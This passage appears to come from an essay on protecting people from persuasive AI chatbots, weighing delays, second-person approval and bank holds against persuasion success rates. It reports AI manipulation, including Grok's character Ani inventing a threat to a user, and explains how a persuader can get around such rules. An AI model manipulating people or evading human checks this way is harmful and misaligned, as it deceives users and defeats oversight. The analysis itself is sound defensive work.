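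Delay helps partly because persuasion fades. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later about 60% of that remained. Sleeping on a decision achieves much less by this route. With about 80% of an effect surviving each week, the share left after one night is

$$0.8^{1/7} \approx 0.97$$

A night's delay therefore has to work by giving people time to check the facts or hear from someone who disagrees. It also works only if they stay away from the chatbot, because an AI companion that talks to its user every evening can renew the effect.

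Requiring a second person's approval greatly reduces the risk from an AI that seldom persuades people, but helps much less against one that usually does. If an AI persuades each person with probability *p*, and the two people decide independently, it persuades both with probability *p*². One chance in a thousand becomes one in a million, but the 65% success rate from the warden experiment would fall only to 43%, and a 99% success rate would fall only to 98%. It is safer if the second person never talks to the AI, so that it has to persuade them through somebody else.

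The second person should also form an opinion before discussing the matter. In some of the group experiments by Carro and colleagues, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the correct one.

These rules have weaknesses. They protect decisions but not beliefs, and they delay good advice along with bad. A persuader can also get around them by inventing an emergency. Grok's character Ani told Adam Hourican that killers were on their way, and people don't wait to respond to a threat like that, although calling a friend might have helped. An AI can also argue against any rule that only the user enforces. A bank's one-day hold on large transfers is harder to get around, because the chatbot isn't talking to the bank.

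This kind of protection is weakest for powerful people. A clerk fooled by a chatbot usually needs a colleague's signature to move a large sum, but the owner of a company may not. If Musk is right that he might be one-shotted, it matters who around him can refuse his orders.
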